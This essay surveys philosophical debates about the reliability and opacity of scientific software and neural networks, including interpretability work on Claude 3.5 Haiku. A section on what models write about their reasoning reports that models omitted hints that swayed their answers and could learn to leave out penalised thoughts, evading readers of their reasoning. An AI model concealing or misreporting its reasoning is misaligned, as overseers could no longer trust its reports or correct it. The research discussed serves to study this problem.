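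The number of paths is not the real obstacle, however, because it barely affects how many tests are needed. Pollsters, similarly, need about the same sample for a country of 100 million people as for one of 10 million. If researchers draw 3,000 test cases at random from the cases in which they will use the program, and it gets all of them right, they can draw the same conclusion as the engineers with the light bulbs, even if the program has 10^30 paths.

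But scientists can seldom meet these conditions. They would have to know the right answer in every test case, and they often run simulations because they don't know it. They also use programs in new circumstances that no earlier test sample could have included. And they keep changing the code, so earlier tests may not apply to the current version.

If programmers design the software so that the 100 branches don't affect one another, they can test both sides of each branch separately, which takes only 200 tests. This is rarely possible for a climate model, because its parts interact. Durán and Formanek report that Symons and Horner themselves think people can still trust the results of software. Their argument shows that a clean test record is weaker evidence than it looks, so reliabilists are right to look for other indicators.

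### Rare but serious errors

Even a sound statistical estimate doesn't measure how serious the errors are. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) answers an objection that Humphreys made in a 2020 talk. Humphreys argued that a single error can be egregious enough to be a reason to stop regarding a program as reliable, even if it barely changes the error rate. He called such errors "statistically insignificant but serious errors".

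Suppose two programs recommend drug doses and each is wrong once in 1,000 cases. The first program's wrong doses are off by 1%, while the second's are 100 times too large. The programs are equally reliable if we count only how often they err, but no sensible hospital would treat them as equals.

A reliabilist can partly deal with this case by distinguishing the doctor's belief that the dose is exactly right from the belief that it is safe. Both programs get the dose exactly right 99.9% of the time, but the first program's dose may always be safe, while the second's is unsafe once in 1,000 cases. The programs therefore differ in reliability for the belief that matters most, which is that the dose is safe.

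This answer doesn't work for Durán's own example, a program that identifies criminal suspects from images of their faces. Each of its errors identifies the wrong person, so there is no milder belief to fall back on. Durán accepts that Humphreys has raised a real problem and proposes different responses for different causes of error.

If the error may have been random, researchers should run the program again under similar conditions. An error that recurs in independent runs is very unlikely to be bad luck. If it doesn't recur, the program may still be reliable. If the circumstances have changed, for example because people have started wearing masks, researchers should suspend their trust in the face recognition program until it works with masks or people stop wearing them. If they were relying on the wrong indicator, as Wu and Zhang did, they should replace it with a better one.

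The hardest case is an indicator that nobody thought of. For example, NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman named Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Durán proposes that doctors and researchers scrutinize the output, since they can check her medical history and overrule the program. He concedes that checking every output would defeat the program's purpose, so he recommends this only for critical cases, such as a newly flagged patient.

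These responses mostly cover what to do once somebody has noticed an error. They don't show that it was reasonable to trust the program beforehand, and Humphreys could say that the hospital with the dangerous dosing program needs to know whether trusting it is reasonable before the first overdose. Durán replies that no theory of knowledge can rule out all serious errors, and he worries that abandoning a program after a single serious error may do more harm than good. His point is fair for programs that people can keep using with extra checks, but it is less persuasive if the next error might kill someone and nobody knows what would trigger it.

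Durán's best-known example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software failed while converting a 64-bit number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit whole number, which can't be larger than 32,767. The code came from Ariane 4, where it had always worked. Durán regards the failure as statistically insignificant because the software had succeeded so often before.

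But the error was not rare for Ariane 5, because the software would have failed on any flight with the same trajectory. Durán's 2026 chapter defines reliability as a tendency over an appropriate range of cases, and by that definition the software was never reliable for the new rocket. The engineers had relied on its record from the earlier rocket, which covered the wrong range of cases.

### Knowing how a tool can fail

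To choose the right range, somebody has to know where a program is likely to fail. Alvarado raises this objection in *Challenges for computational reliabilism*, arguing that people can't judge a tool's reliability without some idea "of the sources and the nature of possible errors" (quoted in Schmidt and Blatt, 2026, *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*).

A mercury thermometer illustrates his point. It might give accurate readings through a hundred mild winters, but someone who knows how it works knows it will be useless below about −39°C, where mercury freezes. Someone who had only its past readings could discover this limit by testing it in extreme cold, but would first have to think of doing so. Durán's microscope example also supports the objection, since part of the reason to trust a microscope is that its makers understood optics.

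Durán can reply that the user of the microscope doesn't need to understand optics, as long as someone else does. Schmidt and Blatt develop this idea of shared work using the example of KIARA, a project to build a robot that can explore a building for police and rescue workers and map the radiation inside. Hundreds of unknown programmers may have contributed to the robot's software, and a police officer looking for a dirty bomb can't examine their work.

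Schmidt and Blatt therefore want certifiers, institutions that test such systems against public standards and remain open to criticism. They would receive a "construction model", which lists the main parts of the system, how they interact, which problems its developers foresee, and what the developers have done about them. European law already requires technical documentation from the makers of general-purpose AI models. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that reliabilism still requires some transparency, although under their proposal the certifier needs most of it and the police officer much less.

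The officer still needs to know the system's limits. The robot's radiation map is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, so it may miss a contaminated gas or liquid. A label on the screen that reads "door, 100%" may convince a novice that there is a door, while someone who knows the recognition software would be more cautious. Schmidt and Blatt infer that reliability belongs to the whole process by which a particular person forms a belief, including how she interprets the output. The same program can therefore be part of a reliable process for an expert but not for a novice.

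They also think that the required reliability rises with the ethical stakes, and they support this with an example from the debate about knowledge. A man wants to deposit a cheque on a Friday, but he sees a long queue at the bank and drives home because he remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays. Many people would say he knows it will be open if a delay would cost him only a small fine, but they are less willing to say so if a delay would be disastrous, although his evidence is the same.

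Schmidt and Blatt acknowledge that philosophers dispute this conclusion. One could also say that the man knows just as much in both cases, but that in the second he shouldn't act before checking. This fits Durán and Jongsma's distinction between believing a result and acting on it. On either account, the hospital with two dosing programs should demand much stronger evidence before it uses the one that might cause a hundredfold overdose.

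### Imaging black holes with opaque methods

Astronomers who make images of black holes can't directly check whether the images are right, so their work is a demanding test for reliabilism. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, examine the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes with the resolution of a single Earth-sized dish. The network covers only a few points of that imaginary dish, and many different images fit its sparse and noisy data. Programs have to fill the gaps with assumptions, such as how smooth the image should be.

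The network published its first image, of the black hole M87* in the galaxy M87, in 2019, using data from 2017. An image from 2021 data didn't appear until 2025, and planned extensions will produce far more data. Machine learning could speed up the analysis, but if the model is opaque, astronomers may wonder whether they are seeing the black hole or a product of its training.

Doboszewski and Elder think that astronomers can trust opaque machine learning if other methods provide independent checks. They start from an easier case, a search for asteroid trails in old images from the Hubble Space Telescope. In that search, 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 trails. Researchers used the volunteers' classifications to train a program and ran it on the full archive. The program found 2,487 new candidates, and the researchers confirmed 1,701 of them.

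Three features of this search suggest conditions for trusting such a program. People had already explored the domain, so they had an accepted standard to measure the program against. They could in principle have done the same work more slowly by other means. Experts also checked what the program found. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that the astronomers didn't need to know how the program recognised a trail.

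The scientists did not confirm 786 of the candidates, almost a third, so the program alone was not especially reliable. The process became reliable when experts checked the program's output, as Schmidt and Blatt would expect. However, experts who look only at the candidates will not find the trails that the program missed.

At the edge of current knowledge, there may be no accepted standard to compare results with. Doboszewski and Elder base a fourth condition on what the Event Horizon Telescope team did with its conventional programs. The team made images with several methods and many settings, and trusted only the features that most of the images shared. The ring of light around the black hole was one such feature. Bright spots on the ring moved when the method changed, so the team treated their positions as artifacts.

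This is robustness analysis, one of Durán and Formanek's original sources of reliability. It lets astronomers check whether an opaque network agrees with their other methods. It gives them much less reason to trust the network when it shows something that no other method can detect. Doboszewski and Elder accept this limit, and think astronomers with independent checks have little need for explainable models. They also note that a mistake about a distant black hole is unlikely to hurt anyone, whereas courts and hospitals may have ethical reasons to insist on transparency.

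### Why the simulations of Sagittarius A* remain a problem

Astronomers infer a black hole's physical properties by comparing its image with simulations of hot, magnetised plasma in strong gravity. Doboszewski and Elder argue that the simulations used for Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, are opaque in a harmful way, even though they involve no machine learning.

The Event Horizon Telescope team listed 11 observed facts that a good model of Sagittarius A* should reproduce, such as its size, its brightness at certain wavelengths, and how much it varies. None of the team's standard models passed all 11 tests, though two passed the nine that didn't measure variability. Six models with less common assumptions passed all 11 tests at first, but each failed at least one when the team reanalysed them with longer runs.

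A model can fail a test without being opaque, but Doboszewski and Elder are troubled that the team can't tell why these models fail. The physics may be incomplete, one of the observations may be wrong, or the numerical methods may have distorted a prediction. Many of the models would fit if their variability were about 30% lower, and the team has several ideas about what might lower it but doesn't know which is right. For M87*, by contrast, the team can identify a clear class of models that reproduce the observations.

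A reliabilist can accept all of this, since a model that fails its tests has not earned trust. But astronomers can learn from the indicators only that they should distrust the models, not what to change. For that they need to know which assumptions produce the excess variability, which is the kind of understanding Beisbart asks for. Astronomers didn't need to look inside the asteroid program because they had another way to correct its mistakes, but they have no other way to correct the plasma simulations.

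The problem can also affect methods that are easy to understand. An algorithm called PRIMO produced an image of M87* about twice as sharp as the original. It uses a relatively transparent kind of machine learning, with no deep neural network. But it learned what black holes look like from the same type of plasma simulation, so any bias in those simulations may reappear in its images.

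## Whether trained neural networks can be made transparent

Astronomers can't explain why their simulations of Sagittarius A* vary too much, but they know what the parts of those simulations stand for, because people wrote the equations to describe plasma and gravity. Nobody chose a meaning for any of the weights in the weather model AIFS. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes trained networks opaque in a way that simulations are not. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a network stand for after it has been trained.

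### Parameters without an assigned meaning

The programmer knew before running the coffee simulation that k stood for the rate of cooling. Suppose she instead trains a network to predict the coffee's temperature one minute ahead from its present temperature and the room's. If the network has only two weights, training on accurate data will bring them close to 0.905 and 0.095, and a physicist will see at once that the gap between the coffee's temperature and the room's shrinks by about a tenth every minute. A network with 100 nodes in a middle layer could predict equally well, but it would spread the same relationship over 300 weights, none of which would by itself be the rate of cooling.

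According to *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), a trained neural network is mathematically transparent because people can write it out as a function, but they generally can't interpret that function in terms of what they are studying. The paper adds that nobody can know which algorithm a deep network carries out, because the algorithm develops by itself during training. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, attributes the problem to what scientists do. On many theories, a model represents its target because scientists interpret it as doing so, and they don't do this when they apply a general-purpose network with few theoretical constraints.

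Humphreys called the problem representational opacity. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) explains that Humphreys considered a network's representations implicit, because people have to infer what they refer to, often without knowing how. He also considered them distributed, because many nodes together represent one feature and each node helps to represent many features. In *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, Alvarado and Humphreys (2017) asked whether some of these representations are "permanently unknowable" (quoted in Ratti). A psychiatrist who helps to build a program for brain scans might have it measure the thickness of the cortex, a quantity her colleagues already use. A neural network that constructs its own features from the pixels may instead rely on quantities that have no name in psychiatry.

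Ratti thinks that Humphreys overstates the difficulty, because it obstructs only some goals. Biologists who want to explain a cancer by its mechanism would have to match the network's parts to biological entities and processes, which Ratti considers impossible for the large models that perform best. If they only want to sort tumours into types, they can compare the network's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements. He is right about the sorting, but only because the biologists have another way to check the results, which leaves the network as opaque as before.

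### How a network learns and what it learns

The philosopher Florian Boge separates opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it has learned. One of his examples is a study in which physicists trained a network to pick out signs of a hypothetical new particle in simulated data. They found out what the network relied on by changing the data, without examining the network's weights. They first reweighted the data so that the particle's mass no longer helped distinguish signal from background. For one version of the particle, the network could then no longer tell the two apart. For another version, it still did better than guessing until they also removed a quantity related to the directions in which other particles flew off.

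Other researchers have tracked how much information each layer keeps about the input during training, and their work did not depend on what the data represented. Since people can study how the computation works without studying what the network learned, and vice versa, Boge regards these as two independent dimensions of opacity. He thinks simulations have only the first kind, because an algorithm that people wrote contains everything that turns the starting values into results.

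Climate models make this contrast look less sharp. Doboszewski and Elder quote Winsberg's remark that climate modellers do not always fully understand which features account for a model's successes and failures. People wrote the tuned cloud formulas and workarounds in these models, but perhaps nobody remembers what they do. Still, climate modellers start out knowing what the parts of their model mean and lose track of some of them, whereas a network's developers start out knowing what almost none of its parts mean.

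Anders Søgaard, who works on language models, denies that neural networks are opaque in any unique way. He calls a network inference-opaque if experts can't say, on inspection, why it gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opaque if they can't say how the training data led to its parameters. He takes a model that everyone considers transparent, such as a small decision tree, and asks whether adding one suspected property would make it opaque. He tries five properties: size, continuous values, nonlinearity, parameters without assigned meaning, and training in small batches whose order affects the result. He concludes that only size is enough to cause inference-opacity, and only sensitivity to batch order is enough to cause training-opacity.

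The two coffee networks support his view. Nobody assigned meanings to either network's parameters, but the physicist could read the one with two weights. Even that network is training-opaque if nobody recorded the order in which it was trained on the temperatures.

Søgaard also proposes, as a bold hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque. A formula from population biology makes this doubtful if size means the number of parameters, as it does for him. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, use it to illustrate sensitivity to starting conditions:

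x_next = 4x (1 − x)

After ten rounds, the formula gives about 0.53 if the starting value is 0.51 and about 0.996 if it is 0.52. Someone could calculate either result in a few minutes but couldn't see from the formula why the results are so far apart. Søgaard could answer that ten rounds make a larger model than one, but he would then need a measure of size that counts steps as well as parameters.

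### Why training is hard to follow

Stein and Raidl study what they call learning opacity, a lack of understanding of how a network's weights evolve during training. Developers can have the code, the data and every intermediate weight, and still be unable to explain why the weights evolved as they did. Stein and Raidl therefore look for the cause in the training process itself, and find that it shares three properties with complex systems in nature: sensitivity to starting conditions, feedback, and sensitivity to the environment.

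Training starts from random weights, which a program draws from a distribution that developers choose. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl describe, changing only the parameters of this distribution altered the test error by up to 12%. In another, a network learned its task with one setting but failed to converge with a different setting.

Feedback comes from the rule for adjusting the weights. In simplified form, each weight w changes at every step according to

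w_new = w − ε × (slope of the error with respect to w)

where ε sets the size of the step. The slope depends on the current values of all the other weights, so every adjustment changes the conditions for the next adjustment of the rest. Researchers can seldom derive on paper how a realistic network will develop under this rule. They run experiments and generalise from them, and Stein and Raidl point out that such experiments often favour the result the researchers hoped for.

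The training data are the network's environment, and even their order matters. Some developers show a network simple shapes before more varied ones. In a study by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, an imperceptible change to one training image reversed the network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

Because a network could hardly learn without these properties, Stein and Raidl suspect that some of its opacity is irreducible. They say the search for ways to reduce it, other than building interpretable programs from the start, "might be a pipe dream".

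Their own example of the network that failed to converge suggests a more hopeful conclusion. Kaiming He and his colleagues, who ran that experiment in 2015, could explain the failure. Their network used a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. With the unsuitable setting, each layer roughly halved the variance of the signal, so about a billionth was left after 30 layers. They calculated this on paper and used the result to choose a better setting. Meteorologists also understand a good deal about the atmosphere, even though it has all three properties.

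The argument also concerns training, not the finished network, whose weights no longer change. Someone might work out what the network does without learning why training produced that result. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest looking for simpler descriptions at a coarser level, which is roughly what interpretability researchers do.

### The network that learned to add

The classic success is a small network that Neel Nanda and his colleagues reverse-engineered in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Its task was addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. On such a clock, 100 plus 50 is 37, because 150 is one full turn plus 37. The researchers trained the network, which had more than 200,000 parameters, on 30% of the 12,769 (113²) possible sums, and it eventually got the others right too.

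By studying the weights and activity of the network, they recovered the algorithm it had learned. It places each number on a circle. The number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency, and the network represents this angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the two numbers a and b in the way that trigonometry textbooks describe:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

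sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score based on

cos(w(a + b − c))

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum. With k = 1, the correct answer, 37, would score 1 and the wrong answer 38 would score 0.998, so a small error could put 38 ahead. The network added up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer gets 5 and 38 gets about −2.

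The researchers tested this account by removing frequencies from the network's output. Without the five frequencies, the network could no longer add, but removing all the others did no harm. The case therefore refutes the general claim that nobody can know which algorithm a network has developed during training.

For thousands of rounds of training, the network did very well on the sums it had seen and badly on new ones, and then it rapidly improved on those too. Stein and Raidl list this, called grokking, among the puzzles of training. Nanda and his colleagues used their account of the algorithm to measure its growth, and found that it had been developing throughout the long period without visible improvement. Performance on new sums rose sharply as training removed the answers that the network had memorised. This is the sort of coarse description that Stein and Raidl recommend, although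 it doesn't explain why training settled on those five frequencies.

Later work showed that not every network adds in this way. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and his colleagues found that some networks take the average of the two points on the circle instead of multiplying sines and cosines. For the horizontal coordinate, this gives

½ (cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2)

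The vertical coordinate works the same way, so the midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on the sum of a and b. But if a and b are on almost opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and gives little information about the sum, so the network has to rely on its other frequencies. Small changes to the architecture or the starting weights could change which algorithm a network learned, and some networks combined several. In 2025, Gavin McCracken and his colleagues argued that these are all versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. Researchers agree about the circles and frequencies but not about which description should be called the algorithm.

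The task was also unusually favourable because its correct answers were known and the network had arrived at mathematics that people had used for centuries. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish between verifying that a network uses a concept researchers already have in mind and discovering one they don't. If a network relies on something nobody has named, as Humphreys feared, researchers have no existing description of it to consult.

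### Tracing circuits in a language model

In a large language model, researchers can't usually read one neuron at a time, because the same neuron may respond to several unrelated things. In March 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a method for dealing with this in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues). The method has four steps:

1. The researchers train a substitute for part of the model. It imitates the output of the original layers, but it has millions of units called features, of which only a few are active at once.
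2. They label a feature by looking at the passages of text that activate it.
3. For one prompt, they calculate how strongly the active features influenced one another and the output. They remove the weak connections, group similar features and draw the rest as a graph.
4. They suppress or replace features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas becoming active after those for Dallas and before those for the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step rather than a memorised link between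 Dallas and Austin.

The researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only part of the computation. In tests on a smaller model, the substitute predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time when it ran on its own. For a single prompt, the method corrects the difference with error terms, which stand for unexplained computation. The graphs also didn't explain the model's attention, meaning which earlier words it draws on at each point, and for some prompts that was the most interesting part. Later in 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a way of tracing attention as well.

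People needed a few hours to understand one graph, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Crooked Timber suggests that people can treat opacity as a trade-off between the benefit of an output and the effort of following the steps behind it. At three hours per prompt, explaining a million answers would take about 1,500 years of full-time work. People will do this work for a few important cases at most, unless they can automate it or find circuits that explain many answers together.

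Wetzel and colleagues distinguish local interpretations, which concern a single input, from global ones. They also distinguish mechanistic interpretations, which concern the operations inside the model, from functional ones, which relate its inputs to its outputs. In these terms, LIME is local and functional, circuit tracing is local and mechanistic, and the account of modular addition is global and mechanistic. Nobody has produced a global, mechanistic account of a large language model.

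### What a model writes about its reasoning

Many recent language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. A model produces this text in small pieces, each of which requires a complete pass through the network. The text records the result of each pass but not the computation that produced it. But each piece becomes part of the input for the next pass, so an intermediate result that the model writes down can affect the final answer.

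Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did not add numbers the way it described. When it added 36 and 59, some features estimated the size of the sum while others determined that its last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, a procedure with many explanations in its training text. Training had given it separate abilities to add and to explain addition, with no guarantee that they would match.

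In that case the model gave its explanation after the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the reasoning that models write before answering. The researchers asked models questions with and without a hint at a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor had recommended it. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so an accurate account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. The models mentioned it in well under half of such cases.

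The models could answer these questions without writing much down. When a task is too long for a few passes through the network, the model has to store intermediate results somewhere, and its written reasoning is the obvious place. Scott Emmons and his colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that models were much less able to hide what they were doing from a reader of their reasoning when the task required them to write out the steps. Researchers can test whether a step matters by changing it. If they replace a subtotal of 95 with 85 and the final answer stays the same, the model was not relying on that line.

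A model's written reasoning is evidence about its computation, but the value of that evidence depends on the task and on how developers trained the model. If they penalise a model for writing certain thoughts, it may learn to leave them out without changing its behaviour. A circuit graph is harder to influence in this way because nobody rewards the model for how its graph looks, although the people who label the graph can still make mistakes.

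### Several explanations for one network

Even a correct circuit may allow more than one explanation. Consider a network that has to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, x and y, is 1. It has two middle nodes:

h₁ = max(0, x + y)

h₂ = max(0, x + y − 1)

The network's output is h₁ − 2h₂. One researcher says that the network counts the ones and subtracts two if both inputs are 1. Another says that it computes whether at least one input is 1 (h₁ − h₂) and whether both are (h₂), then subtracts the second value from the first. Both accounts give the right output for all four inputs.

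Interfering with the network doesn't settle which account is right, because each account passes the tests based on it. Suppose both inputs are 1, so h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1. The first researcher sets h₂ to 0 and leaves the count, h₁, at 2. The output becomes 2, as she predicted, because the network no longer subtracts anything from the count. The second researcher wants to change only the answer to "are both 1?", so he has to keep h₁ − h₂ at 1. He sets h₂ to 0 and h₁ to 1, and the output becomes 1, as he predicted.

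*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Maxime Méloux and his colleagues, reports the same problem in small networks trained on logical functions. A systematic search found that many different parts of one network could reproduce its behaviour, and that a single part often had many interpretations that satisfied the usual criteria. Denis Sutter and his colleagues proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). Researchers often say that a network carries out an algorithm if they can translate the network's states into the algorithm's and interventions on both have matching effects. The paper shows that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network carries out any algorithm by this standard, because the translation can perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

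Researchers can address this problem by allowing only simple translations, such as weighted sums, but this assumes that networks store information in a form those translations can recover. They can also prefer the account that predicts the effects of interventions nobody used to find it. Sometimes the choice doesn't matter, since both researchers in the example fully understand the small network. It matters when they want to change what a network does, or to claim that a model used information about one thing and not another.

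Another control is to apply the same method to an untrained network. Thomas Heap and his colleagues did this in 2025 with sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to the method that finds features in circuit tracing. The features they found in language models with random weights scored about as well on an automatic measure of interpretability as those from trained models. High scores alone therefore can't show that researchers have found something the model learned. Interventions are better evidence, because the California features would not have led the model to answer "Sacramento" if they had nothing to do with states and capitals.

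According to Doboszewski and Elder, Sullivan distinguishes external opacity, which concerns the link between a model and the world, from internal opacity, which concerns whether the altered cases that people extract from a model capture how it works.

### What a recovered circuit provides

The network for modular addition is small enough that a person with a calculator could do all the arithmetic for one sum in several months of full-time work. She would then know every step, as Humphreys requires, but she would probably not know that the network uses circles. Nanda and his colleagues know about the circles without having worked through the multiplications, so their knowledge is not transparency in Humphreys's sense. It does help with the question that Beisbart raised against Humphreys, because it gives a reason to count some parts of the computation as relevant and others as leftover noise.

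Beisbart's own standard fits this network much better. Someone who knows the algorithm can say what would happen if the network lost one of its frequencies, and which change would make it confuse 37 with 38. She has most of the abilities on Hills's list. The Dallas graph supports a few such inferences, such as what the model would output if the state were different, but only for that prompt and very similar ones. For three-quarters of the prompts that Anthropic's researchers tried, their graphs didn't support even these limited inferences.

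Creel calls knowledge of the algorithm functional transparency, and the modular addition network has it to a high degree. Circuit tracing provides only a small part of it, but has an important advantage over LIME because it would distinguish between two models that reach the same answers in different ways. Creel also wanted people to be able to find artifacts, and circuit tracing has helped with this. It showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku declined questions about people by default, and that features for familiar names suppressed this tendency. When a name activated these features but the model had no other information about the person, it could make up an answer.

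It is less clear whether any of this makes a model more reliable, or gives people better grounds for thinking that it is. Anyone can run all 12,769 sums through the modular addition network in a moment, and the result is better evidence of whether it works than the trigonometric explanation. Large models have far too many possible inputs for that, so an explanation could help by showing where to test. Given the finding about familiar names, for example, testers could ask about people who are only slightly famous. In 2024, Jason Gross and his colleagues used their understanding of very small networks, trained to find the largest number in a list, to prove that the networks would reach a certain accuracy. Better understanding led to shorter proofs, but small unexplained errors accumulated and weakened the guarantees, which would be a much bigger problem in a large model.

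In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind compared methods for detecting harmful requests from a language model's internal activity, including kinds of request absent from the training data. Sparse autoencoders, which break that activity down into features people can label, did worse than a linear probe, a simpler method that uses a weighted sum of the activity, with weights fitted to examples. The probe doesn't explain how the model recognises a harmful request, but a reliabilist would still choose it because it performed better. The DeepMind team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority in its research.

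## Whether an opaque model can help us understand the world

Interpretability researchers study a network to understand the network itself, but a dermatologist or cosmologist who trains one usually wants to understand skin cancer or galaxies. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that people can learn why something happens from a model that nobody understands. She says the usual obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is meant to explain.

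### Schelling's model and its missing evidence

Sullivan starts with Schelling's segregation model. In the version she discusses, a household stays put if at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own type, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square.

People can ask how Schelling's model of segregation works, how segregation could arise, or why real cities are segregated. Reading the model's rules answers the first question. For the second, the model provides what philosophers call a how-possibly explanation, since it shows that mild preferences about neighbors could produce segregation even without institutional racism. Answering the third requires evidence that real people move for this reason. Schelling had none when he published the model, and the idea went untested until the early 1990s, when W. A. V. Clark found limited support for it. If institutional racism had turned out to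 cause all segregation, the model would not explain segregation in any real city, even though its rules would be just as clear.

A transparent model can fail to explain anything real, and Sullivan also argues that a partly opaque one can succeed. A programmer can compute 7! by multiplying upwards from 1, or by defining it as 7 × 6! and working down. A climate scientist whose model uses factorials doesn't need to know which method the computer follows. Sullivan calls this ignorance an implementation black box. Someone studying segregation similarly doesn't need to know which household moved first.

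She accepts that a person who knew only that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out would learn nothing about preferences. But she thinks neural networks are not this opaque, because developers know how they trained the networks and can find out roughly what the networks respond to. One method is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output.

### Three equally opaque networks

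Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained the first, Deep Patient, on the medical records of about 700,000 people. They tested its predictions of 78 diseases on 76,214 patients, and Sullivan reports a 15% gain in accuracy. Joel Dudley, one of Deep Patient's developers, said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work".

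Deep Patient had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests didn't help predict which patients would develop it. Sullivan infers that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests. The network can suggest hypotheses about disease, but until somebody tests them it doesn't explain why a patient falls ill.

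The second network classifies skin lesions. Andre Esteva and his colleagues trained it on 129,450 labelled images and reported in 2017 that it matched 21 dermatologists at telling cancers from harmless lesions, though Sullivan says they claimed it did better. Doctors already had extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous, and they use appearance to decide on a biopsy. Sullivan therefore thinks the network can help a doctor understand and explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. It may also reveal new visual patterns for researchers to investigate. The developers trained it mainly on images of white skin, so it is unreliable for other skin tones, but she thinks this only narrows the population it helps us understand.

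Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski built the third model to infer sexual orientation from faces. They used photographs of white American men and women from dating websites, where users had stated their orientation. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, the model picked out the gay man 91% of the time, compared with 83% for the equivalent task with women. They took this as support for a theory that hormone levels before birth influence sexual orientation, because that theory predicts differences in facial features.

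But they also acknowledged that the model used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, neither of which depends on hormones before birth. They had assumed that orientation is fixed and falls into only two categories, and that people who are open about it online are representative of everyone else. Sullivan adds that other research counts against the theory. At most, the model shows that one can often guess from dating photographs how people describe their orientation, and some critics doubt even that.

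Sullivan concludes that something other than opacity must explain why the three networks offer different amounts of understanding, since all three are equally opaque. This is correct, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless. All three might offer much more understanding if they were less opaque, just as three tomato plants given different amounts of water in the same dark room might all grow much better in the light.

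### Räz and Beisbart's reply

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart make this objection in a reply to Sullivan. They accept that a model needs a well-supported link to its target, but deny that scientists can explain much with a network they don't understand.

They think that her comparison with factorials fails because a programmer who calls a factorial function knows exactly what it computes. Nobody has such a description of a network that reads handwritten digits. Even if each image has only 28 × 28 pixels, all either black or white, the number of possible images is

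2^784 ≈ 10^236

People can label only a tiny fraction of these, and the rule the network actually follows is too complicated to state. Schelling's model is different because he chose its rules himself and anyone can reason about them.

Räz and Beisbart also question whether Deep Patient provides a how-possibly explanation. It shows that one model can predict many diseases, but it doesn't provide a possible cause of schizophrenia in the way that Schelling's model provides one for segregation. Their objection seems right, and it removes much of the support that Sullivan's argument gets from comparing the two models.

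In their view, saliency maps don't fill the gap, because each map describes the network's behaviour only near one image. Some maps may not even do that. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and his colleagues found that certain methods produced similar maps after the network's weights were scrambled, so those maps can't have depended much on what the network had learned.

A major worry about opaque models is that a network can be right for the wrong reasons, like the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. Researchers don't fully know why networks do well on new cases. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues assigned random labels to training images in a 2017 experiment, and standard networks memorised them. The same networks did well on new images when trained on the correct labels, and existing theory could not explain the difference.

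The skin-lesion network, Sullivan's best case, had a fault of this kind. In 2018, members of the team reported that the network seemed more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. Doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers were more common in pictures of cancers. The medical evidence about moles was as strong as before, but it didn't apply to a judgement based on a ruler.

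Sullivan could classify the ruler as a case of link uncertainty. Räz and Beisbart reply that a network's choice of features is a fact about the network, so people who reduce link uncertainty usually learn something about the model too. The ruler case supports their reply, because scientists can't tell whether the medical evidence applies to the network until they know what the network responds to. But a researcher could find this out by covering the ruler and running the network again, which requires far less transparency than tracing its weights.

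Räz and Beisbart's suggested remedy would help less. They hope mathematicians can prove limits on how badly a network will do on new cases. Such proofs commonly assume that the new cases resemble the training data. A network that relies on rulers could stay within those limits as long as doctors keep putting rulers next to suspicious moles.

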